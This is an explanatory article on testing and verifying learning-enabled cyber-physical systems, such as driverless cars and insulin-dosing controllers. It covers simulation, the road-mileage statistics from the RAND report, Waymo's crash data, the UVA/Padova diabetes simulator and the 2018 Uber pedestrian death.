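# Testing and verifying learning-enabled cyber-physical systems in simulation

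## What these systems are and what a test must show

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls a physical process. Cars, aircraft, power plants and medical pumps are examples. The *cyber physical systems* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, uses a definition from a 2019 international standard, in which the computational and physical parts jointly define the system's behaviour. The same code therefore makes a different system in a heavier car or one with worn brakes.

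Engineers usually draw such a system as a loop. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes a plant (the physical process) and a controller (the software that issues commands), with sensors and actuators passing signals between the two. Traditionally, people designed the controller by hand, whereas a learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. It is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes the weights until the outputs match the examples or earn a high score.

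In a car, the learned component is often a network that takes camera images and outputs the positions of pedestrians and other vehicles. In a drone, it may be the controller, a network that reads tilt, spin and speed many times a second and sets the thrust of each rotor. In an insulin pump, it could be the dosing policy, which uses several hours of glucose readings to set a dose. The drone's feedback loop takes milliseconds and the pump's takes hours, but in each case the output changes the physical state that the next input measures. Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024) list driverless cars, delivery drones and surgical robots among the physical systems that already use machine learning in *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*.

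A trained controller can be better or worse than a hand-designed one. Song and colleagues trained controllers by trial and error for nine industrial systems, including a cruise control, a steam condenser and a rocket lander, and compared them with the hand-designed originals. The trained controllers did not always perform better, and several had trouble with multiple outputs or conflicting requirements.

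### Why older methods fit learned components badly

In conventional software safety, engineers start with a requirement, such as that the car shall not strike a pedestrian, and split it into smaller requirements until they reach lines of code that a reviewer can check against the requirement above them. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles and found that this process fails partway down for a learned component. Developers can still require the component to identify pedestrians, but below that level they have a set of example images instead of a specification, and any such set is incomplete.

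More examples may not solve this problem. Salay and colleagues take up a question from earlier work: "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Rules seem to capture only part of a human category like "pedestrian", and examples have to supply the rest. Engineers can write partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which help filter out false alarms but fall far short of a definition. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) had called the training data the de facto requirements and asked how anyone would know that the data were complete.

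Aviation engineers face the same problem. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that people cannot interpret a neural network's weights, which limits how well engineers can trace a requirement to the part that fulfils it. Code coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, also fails for neural networks. In ordinary software, it shows which branches the tests have not run. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage without revealing anything about what the tests have missed.

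The size of the input also makes these systems hard to test. A tester can try a formula with two inputs on a fine grid of values, but a colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is about 6.2 million numbers, and a day of glucose readings at five-minute steps is 288. No grid covers spaces this large, so a tester who samples them has to hope that the network treats neighbouring inputs alike. It may not. Tran and Xiang note in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (2020) that even slight perturbations of an input can produce wrong outputs, and Koopman and Wagner warn that two inputs that seem almost the same to a person may get different responses. Hand-written programs also have sharp thresholds, but a reader can find them in the code.

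### Testing, verification and validation

Testing means running a system, or a part of one, on chosen inputs and checking what happens. Verification and validation are aims that a test can serve. In Pezze and Young's software-testing textbook, verification checks one description against another, such as code against a design, while validation compares a description or a running system with what people need. An insulin pump that never exceeds the maximum dose in its requirements passes verification on that point, but it fails validation if that maximum is too high for a small child who will wear the pump.

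This field uses "verification" and "validation" more loosely than the textbook does. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define verification as proving that a system meets its requirements, and reserve "formal verification" for a proof that it is safe under all disturbances. A disturbance is anything in a test that the system does not control, such as sensor noise or another driver's move. They call simulated testing of full prototypes "validation" because this testing examines the system in its operating environment. Most of the methods they cover treat the system as a black box, which means a tester feeds in disturbances and observes the outcome without reasoning about the weights inside.

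A self-driving car can be tested against a precise specification even though nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects, distances and time, not pixels. For example, "the car never touches the pedestrian" is a precise requirement. A test of this requirement has to include the car, its brakes, the road and the person on it.

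### A car braking for a pedestrian

A small invented case shows how much the physics matters. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real vehicle. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian appears 25 m ahead and stays there. The camera network needs τ seconds to detect the pedestrian, and during that time the car keeps its speed and covers 15τ metres. The brakes then slow it at 7 m/s², which takes 15²/(2 × 7) = 16.07 m. So

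stopping distance = 15τ + 16.07 m,

and the car fails when this exceeds 25 m, that is, when τ is greater than about 0.595 s.

With a delay of 0.4 s, the car stops 2.9 m short of the pedestrian. With 0.6 s, it reaches the pedestrian at about 1 m/s, and with 0.7 s, at 4.7 m/s. The acceptable delay depends on factors outside the network, such as the road surface. On a wet road that allowed only 5 m/s² of braking, the car would stop in time only if the delay were under about 0.17 s.

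### Why accuracy on a dataset says little about safety

Developers commonly score a camera network on a dataset of labelled images, but the score doesn't determine how often the car will fail. Suppose the network in the example scores 90%, missing the pedestrian in 10% of images, and the camera delivers ten images a second, starting when the pedestrian appears. The car fails if the network misses the pedestrian in the first six images, because the seventh arrives too late, at 0.6 s. If the misses are independent, this happens once in a million encounters. If the network instead misses one pedestrian in ten in every image of that person (perhaps someone in a dark coat at dusk) and always detects the other nine, it still scores 90%, but the car fails in one encounter in ten.

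Feedback is the other problem, along with bunching. In an open-loop test, a network receives recorded inputs that its outputs cannot affect, whereas in a closed-loop test the system's actions change what it senses next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of a popular driving benchmark, points out that replaying recorded data never exposes a model to the results of its own mistakes. A car that steers slightly wrong gets a slightly odd camera view, perhaps unlike anything in recordings of human driving, and may steer worse as a result.

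*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores of seven driving models. The average distance between a model's planned path and the recorded one had no significant rank correlation with the model's closed-loop driving score (−0.36, p = 0.43). The model with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score. With only seven models, a modest link could still exist. A newer open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, rates a four-second plan for collisions, staying on the road and progress. Its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was much stronger, at 0.90 across eight models.

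That is good evidence that recorded data can help to rank models, but ranking models doesn't establish that they are safe. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM's recorded frames, the four models with a score there planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When all six had to drive the turns themselves in three simulators built from real driving recordings, they passed 36% on average, under a more lenient rule. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88–100%, so the turns were feasible.

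Gao and colleagues then intervened to find the cause. Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry, toward whichever side lowered the model's performance more, made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. A sideways shift of 5 cm had almost no effect. When they corrected each plan by the car's heading error, 36 of 71 failed turns succeeded, compared with 3 when they applied a correction of the same size in a random direction. This fits the feedback account well, at least for about half of the failures. The absolute pass rates deserve more caution because models did much better on the simulator their developers had worked with than on the others.

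*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure much closer to the braking example. It concerns Alpamayo-1.5, a network that takes camera images and the car's recent motion and produces a driving path. A simple classifier, given the network's internal representation of the images, could tell scenes with an obstacle from otherwise identical scenes without one almost perfectly (0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so by that measure perception was fine. But in 13 of 24 simulated scenes where a car ahead stopped and only braking would avoid a collision, the model slowed a little and hit the car.

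The information was present but had little influence on the plan. Across 273 real recorded scenes, the length of the planned path tracked the car's current speed but had almost no correlation with the distance to the object ahead. When the experimenters gave the path-generating step the obstacle's exact position, without changing the weights, collisions fell from 13 to none, so the network was able to produce a braking plan even though it mostly had not.

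Recorded driving would hardly reveal this. Human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle in their own lane at speed, so logs contain few such moments, and a model that simply continues at its present speed appears to perform well on the rest. All the hazards in the experiment were simulated, and Cercola and colleagues do not claim to know how often the failure would occur on a road. They do show that a car can fail to stop even when its perception score is nearly perfect.

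### Three tasks in one notation

Corso and colleagues' notation covers most methods for testing whole systems. At each time step of a run, the system's surroundings do something it does not control, called a disturbance. The disturbance trajectory x is the list of all these disturbances in order. The Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as typical disturbances.

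The distribution p(x) describes how probable each trajectory x is in the real environment, and engineers build it from data or expert judgement. The function f represents the system and its surroundings running together. It takes x as input, and its output f(x) is the full sequence of states in the run. For f to give one definite output, x must contain all the randomness, including any random draws inside the software. The specification ψ (psi) can be treated as the set of acceptable runs, so a run satisfies the specification if f(x) ∈ ψ and fails if f(x) ∉ ψ.

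The specifications here are safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens. A single run in which that event occurs refutes the property. A requirement that something good eventually happens is harder to refute by testing, because the good event could still occur after the test ends.

A tester can then ask for one of three things.

- Find a failure, a task known as falsification: find any x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.
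- Find the most likely failure: x* = argmax p(x), subject to f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Estimate the failure probability: P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], with x drawn from p(x).

In the second formula, "argmax" selects the x with the highest p(x) among those that cause a failure. In the third, the expression in braces is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, so its average E is the share of runs that fail when disturbances follow the distribution p. Testers use search methods for the first two tasks and sampling methods for the third.

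With ten possible disturbances at each of 50 time steps, there are 10⁵⁰ trajectories, and in a mature system very few of them may lead to failure. Falsification does not need p(x) and gives engineers a concrete failure to fix, though that failure could be very unlikely. The most likely failure is a better guide to what to fix first, but it does not show how often the system fails, because many individually improbable failures can together be more probable than the most likely one.

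In the braking example, x is a single number, the delay τ. The run f(x) is the car's position and speed over time, and ψ requires that the car stop within 25 m. Any delay above 0.595 s, such as 0.7 s, solves the first task. If long delays are rarer than short ones, the most likely failure has a delay just above 0.595 s, and the car barely reaches the pedestrian. The failure probability is the chance that τ exceeds 0.595 s. Calculating it requires knowing how long the delays are and how often each occurs, which means recording how missed images follow one another as well as how many there are.

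## How much physical testing a rare failure would need

A car's failure probability can be estimated by driving it on real roads and counting its failures, but serious failures are rare per mile, even for human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to travel before anyone could compare its death rate with that figure.

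### Driving without a failure

The simplest case is a fleet that never fails during the test. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of getting through a mile safely. If all miles are independent and equally risky, the chance of n safe miles in a row is Rⁿ. A fleet whose failure rate sits exactly at the limit would therefore pass an n-mile test by luck with probability Rⁿ, and a worse fleet would pass less often. Testers choose a confidence level C and drive far enough that this luck has a probability of only 1 − C:

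C = 1 − Rⁿ.

Moving terms gives Rⁿ = 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(R) = ln(1 − C), so

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For deaths, F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. At 95% confidence, the numerator is −2.996 and the denominator is almost exactly −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years. For rare failures, 95% confidence takes about three times the average distance between failures, which for deaths with human drivers is about 92 million miles.

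The 95% confidence level means that a fleet no safer than human drivers would complete the test without a death at most one time in twenty, not that the fleet has a 95% probability of being safe.

A fleet safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. At half the human death rate, it would have 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and its chance of having none is only 22%. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance is 74%. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to reach the same confidence. Testers could accept 50% confidence, as carmakers sometimes do for vehicle components, but that would still take 64 million miles, or nearly three years for the hundred cars.

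### Measuring the rate, and beating human drivers

Real fleets do have accidents, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to measure a failure rate. If a fleet has x failures, chance makes that count vary by roughly √x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x. Reducing the error to 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, failures. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have 96 deaths, which would take the hundred cars about 400 years.

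The question most people care about is whether the fleet is safer than human drivers. Here the calculation needs the human rate λ₀ and a guess at the fleet's true rate λ:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the fleet's death rate is truly 20% below the human rate, n comes to 11.3 billion miles, which would take 518 years. Dropping the 0.842 reduces n to 5 billion miles, but then the test misses the improvement half the time.

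Kalra and Paddock repeated all three calculations for injuries and crashes. The times assume the same hundred cars.

| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
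| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The columns differ only because crashes are about 174 times as common as deaths, so evidence about crashes builds up about 174 times faster. The crash rate can stand in for the death rate only if the same share of crashes kills someone whether a person or software is driving. A car that avoided minor collisions but very occasionally failed to see a pedestrian while travelling at full speed would have a very low crash rate, but its few crashes would often be fatal.

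The safer a fleet is, the more miles it takes to measure its failure rate. The test still needs about 96 failures, so a fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would have to drive 88 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes fewer miles as the improvement grows, because a larger difference is easier to detect. It would take 215 billion miles to establish a 5% lower death rate, but about 1.1 billion to establish a 50% lower one. For still larger improvements the formula's approximation breaks down, and the fleet needs at least the 275 million miles of the failure-free test.

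### Waymo's road record

At the time of the RAND report, Google's self-driving project had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. The project became Waymo, whose robotaxis now drive more than 4 million miles a week with no human driver, about ten times the pace of RAND's imaginary fleet. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than its human benchmark over more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March. Waymo's newer figures, which cover 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, show 95% fewer of these crashes than the benchmark, 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed.

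The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on few events. Waymo counts 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies that about 58 were expected and three happened. A standard 95% interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction plausibly lies between 85% and 99%, which is still very large. The estimate for injury crashes is more certain because it is based on more events, with roughly 180 crashes against 1,020 expected.

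Nearly all of this comes from the company, so outside checks matter. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) presents a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes that human drivers would never mention, so the researchers kept only the 22% of 736 automated-car crashes, from several companies, that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. They had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places.

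The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is reassuring, although IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports.

Some of the remaining doubts concern the human benchmark. Police never hear about many crashes by human drivers, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Kalra and Paddock had also warned that the human death rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved.

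Empty cars could also make the injury figures look better, since they have no occupants to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Waymo persuasively replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. These objections would erase the injury result entirely only if the benchmark were more than five times too high, which seems very unlikely.

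The comparison counts every crash, regardless of who caused it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes involving driverless cars from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

### Too few miles for deaths

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. This does not settle whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. A fleet with no deaths would only just reach 95% confidence that its rate is lower, and a fleet with one death would fall short.

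Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result on them. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes fatal crashes and contains about three crashes in total, so at most about three were fatal. Waymo cannot always obtain the police report it needs to classify a crash, so some crashes may be misclassified.

With numbers this small, one decision about what to count can change the answer. Police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) said a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. A rule that counts fatal crashes regardless of fault would include this death, though the death is weak evidence about how well the Waymo drives.

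If the fleet is much safer than human drivers, it could show a death rate below the national one by about spring 2027. At 4 million miles a week, it would by then have driven 435 million miles, which is enough if there has been no more than one death. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take more than 40 years at that pace, and far longer if the rate is well below the human one. For now, Waymo cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

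### The evidence came after release

Waymo's record refutes the RAND argument only in part. Kalra and Paddock argued that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before releasing cars for public use, and they recommended pilot studies as an intermediate step. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and Waymo (2023) reported on its first million driverless miles more than two years later. A million miles without a death would show, at 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below 300 per 100 million miles, 275 times the human rate.

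Waymo had driven many more miles with a test driver behind the wheel. Those miles are harder to interpret, because a driver who takes over can prevent a crash that testers want to count. Engineers then have to work out whether the car would have crashed if the driver had not taken over.

The decision to release therefore had to rest on other evidence. Before a release, Waymo completes a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system is safe enough. It treats the road data as a later check on that process. A low crash rate after release is evidence that the process worked, though it doesn't show which parts of it contributed. That evidence also comes from only one company. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise, Zoox or any other company because they do not publish their driverless mileage, and a company with poor results has less reason to publish it.

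### When old miles count for new software

Waymo changed its software many times over the 271 million miles, so they do not all come from one system. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that every update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience. Changes in the surroundings can also invalidate it. Waymo pools the miles anyway, arguing that splitting them would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions. It notes that studies of automatic emergency braking often pool cars from several manufacturers.

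Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the whole service affects injuries, but it is a poor way to judge the release now on the road. If a faulty update made injury crashes five times as frequent for one week, the fleet would have about 13 that week instead of three. The company would surely notice, yet the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles. Serious crashes are so rare that even at five times the usual rate, the fleet would most likely have none in a week.

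The RAND formula also gives the distance needed to judge a new release without evidence from earlier ones. To detect that an update had doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have to drive about 18 million miles, which would take between four and five weeks at Waymo's pace. For serious crashes, it would have to drive about 1.1 billion miles, which would take more than five years. A developer that updates every few weeks will never collect that much evidence on one version, so it has to reuse some evidence from earlier versions.

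Some of the evidence from miles driven with old software carries over to new software quite safely. In the notation of disturbances x and system f, old miles contain information about p(x), which describes how often pedestrians step out, at what distance and in what light. New software does not change pedestrians' behavior much, although a car that drives more assertively will meet somewhat different situations. Old miles also contain information about f, the car's response, which an update can make worse. In the braking example, the car stops in time with a detection delay of 0.4 s. If an update adds 0.2 s, the car hits the pedestrian, and no number of successful stops by the old version would have revealed this.

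How far the old record of f applies depends on the change. If engineers alter only the software that unlocks the doors for passengers, and can show that it doesn't affect driving, the old driving record should stand. A corrected braking rule is harder, but engineers can identify the situations where it applies and retest those. Retraining a perception network is much harder, because it can change weights throughout the network, so nobody can list in advance the images that the new version will handle differently. A higher average score doesn't help much, because the new version may still miss some pedestrians whom the old one detected.

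A more indirect argument for counting old miles is that they are evidence about the developer. If a company has issued 100 releases and none was dangerous, the formula for failure-free miles works with releases in place of miles. At 95% confidence, fewer than about 3% of its releases are dangerous. This assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones and that the company would have noticed a dangerous one. A switch to a new kind of network would make the first assumption less plausible, and the second is doubtful for the rarest failures. Even if both hold, a 3% chance of a dangerous release is not very reassuring for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

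A new place raises the same problem as a new release, because road evidence applies only to the part of a system's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work) where the fleet has driven. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has few freeway miles, and none of the five areas in the comparison gets much snow. The service has also spread to cities outside the comparison, including Nashville, Orlando and San Diego, where Waymo announced larger service areas in October 2026.

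Waymo's good record on the more common kinds of crash carried over to Atlanta, the latest addition to the five, which has its own road layout and traffic. In the first 5.4 million miles there, Waymo found 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than the local benchmark, and both differences were statistically significant. There were also no serious or fatal crashes, but only 1.2 would be expected at the benchmark rate, so an average human driver would have had about a 30% chance of the same record.

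## Danger, cost and access as reasons to simulate

Some tests are impractical on the physical system even when a few runs would be enough. A test might hurt someone, or it might need a prototype that does not exist yet or a humanoid robot that the tester cannot afford. In 2008, a US regulator accepted simulated tests of insulin controllers in place of animal trials.

### Tests that could injure someone

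Testing a car's automatic brakes with a real child would be too dangerous, so test tracks use a soft dummy on a moving platform. The dummy works well for a simple crossing but is a poor imitation of a child who hesitates and turns back. There is no equivalent dummy for an insulin overdose. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause seizures, coma or death, so testers need either an animal or a model to study how a pump that delivers too much affects the body.

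People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. An artificial pancreas gives it to them automatically. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it. Developers traditionally tested such algorithms on animals before asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test them on people. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes how a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova replaced the animal tests. Cobelli (2022), who helped develop the simulator, dates the FDA's acceptance of it to 18 January 2008. On 17 April that year, the agency allowed a human trial solely on the basis of simulated tests.

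The simulator, now known as UVA/Padova, connects the algorithm under test to three models. The first models the body, following glucose from a meal through the stomach and gut into the blood and then the tissues that use it. Insulin speeds up that use and slows the liver's production of glucose. Setting the model's 26 free parameters, such as sensitivity to insulin, produces one virtual patient, and the 2008 version had 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The second model imitates a glucose sensor, including its time lag, calibration errors and noise. For one commercial sensor, 68.5% of real errors were within 10 mg/dl (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood), compared with 66.7% of simulated ones. The third model covers the pump and the slow passage of insulin from under the skin into the blood.

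Kovatchev and colleagues used the simulator for a test that no ethics board would allow on real patients. They jammed a virtual insulin pump at its maximum rate until it emptied its 300-unit reservoir, about six days' supply for the simulator's average adult. The virtual patients started with a blood sugar of 110 mg/dl. One who was extremely sensitive to insulin fell to 70 mg/dl, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, in 37.5 minutes, while a very insensitive one took more than two hours. An alarm for this fault therefore has to work within about half an hour.

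The argument for replacing animals with virtual patients was that hundreds of varied virtual patients cover the differences between people better than a small group of animals can. That is reasonable, but the first virtual patients were based on less data than their number suggests. The developers had reliable data on how the parameters vary only for adults without diabetes (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014, *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*). They kept that variation and shifted some of the averages to represent type 1 diabetes, then changed the averages again to represent adolescents and children.

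*A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the 2008 version also underestimated low blood sugar. In a safety test, this is worse than overestimating it. The 2013 version made insulin act more strongly as glucose falls and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the model's valid range from a single meal to a single day. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the model still lacked physical activity in 2022, although activity can change glucose a great deal.

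The FDA accepted results from the simulator as grounds for starting a human trial, but the simulator never replaced such trials. Kovatchev and colleagues call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". They also warn that it would be premature to call the simulator FDA-approved, since the agency had accepted it only for certain preclinical experiments. Many later papers call it "FDA-approved" anyway, which is misleading if it suggests that a good simulated result shows a controller to be safe for patients.

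### Learned controllers and virtual patients

Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, is particularly dangerous to train on real patients because the errors would be wrong doses. *GUIDE* (2026) reports that developers build and evaluate most such dosing algorithms on the UVA/Padova simulator. In a typical example, *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) used no real patients because of this danger. It simulated each virtual adult for 44 days, with a dosing decision every three minutes, and used the last 14 days as the test.

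A controller can do well on the virtual patient it trained on and worse on others. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured this in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a new simulator based on the UVA/Padova models. They used eight training methods designed to respect safety limits to produce policies that recommended insulin doses and meals. Each policy trained on one virtual patient and was then tested on nine others of the same age group and diabetes type for seven days. The main score was time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl. With seven of the methods, policies averaged 83–89% on the training patients and 74–78% on the others, while the eighth method did badly on both.

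Some drop in performance is unsurprising after training on a single patient, and a developer could train on more. But the experiment could not reasonably have been run with people. It tested 72 policies, one for each combination of eight methods, three types of diabetes and three age groups. A single pass through the test takes about 4,500 patient-days, or more than 12 years, and a third of the patients would have been children.

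Kwon and colleagues also added a safeguard that forecasts the effect of each proposed dose and steers the policy away from dangerous ones. In type 1 diabetes, the safeguard raised time in range by 3 to 8 points for six of the eight methods. But the forecasting network was trained on data from the simulator, so the gain is weak evidence of how well it would forecast a real patient's response.

Researchers have tested a few learned controllers on people. In the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), 15 adults tried a neural-network controller at a hotel and spent 86% of the time in their target glucose range, compared with 87% using a conventional algorithm. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a smaller trial by Pryor and colleagues, in which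 six adults used a network for a week of ordinary life and spent 68% of the time in range without announcing their meals. That network closely copied an existing algorithm, and 99% of its small doses differed from the original's by less than 0.032 units. A trial of such a copy is probably much easier to justify than a trial of a policy that learned its own dosing strategy.

### A death during a road test

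Road testing can kill people. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

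The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement and so treated her as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back from braking for one second, as designed, before sounding an alert and starting to plan a gradual slowdown. The employee had been looking down towards a phone for most of the last six seconds. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

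The car lost its chance to stop in time during the confusion over labels. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away and could have stopped in about 28 m at the braking rate from the earlier example, 7 m/s². At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 m away and could no longer stop in time, but full braking would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph.

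The NTSB gave the employee's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers among the contributing factors. Those are failures in how Uber ran its road tests, and better supervision might well have prevented the death without any simulation. But Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and watching a system that rarely fails is dull, which makes a human monitor an unreliable safeguard.

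Simulating a pedestrian crossing mid-block would have exposed the fault without endangering anyone. But the engineers who left jaywalkers out of the design could also have left them out of the simulated tests.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its factory-fitted emergency braking would have done. Uber's system switched that braking off whenever it was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo ran 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The result is plausible but probably somewhat generous, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than the 43 mph limit the NTSB gives for the pedestrian function.

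### What a physical test costs

Uber's 50,000 trips also give an idea of how much labour road testing takes. The car passed the same stretch of road twice, 23.5 minutes apart. At that pace, 50,000 loops would take one driver nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. For part of the programme, Uber had put two people in each car.

Suppose a test driver earns $25 an hour, and a simulator runs in real time on a processor rented for $1 an hour. Driving one loop then costs about $10 in wages, plus the cost of the car, its sensors and its repairs. Simulating the whole loop costs about 40 cents, and simulating only the ten seconds around a pedestrian crossing costs about a third of a cent. Skipping the uneventful driving therefore cuts the cost by a larger factor than moving the whole loop into simulation does.

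For insulin the gap is wider, because the simulator also runs much faster than real time. *Diabetes Technology* reports that 24 hours of simulated glucose control takes under two seconds to compute. In the hotel trial, 15 people wore each of two systems for 20 hours, or 600 hours in all. Simulating 600 hours would take less than a minute, and simulating a day for all 300 virtual patients would take less than ten minutes.

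More detailed models lose much of this advantage. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of simulated clinical trials, gives typical computing times of seconds to minutes for models that, like UVA/Padova, represent the body as a few connected compartments. A model with the full three-dimensional anatomy of an organ can take hours per run on a high-performance computer.

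Physical tests also damage things. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, so better software would not necessarily have prevented them. Robot tests also take labor, because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an article in the newsletter itcanthink, lists this resetting among the reasons robot competitions are expensive. It adds that large-scale simulation is not cheap either. Someone has to build and check the simulator, which may not be worth the effort for a test that will run only a few times.

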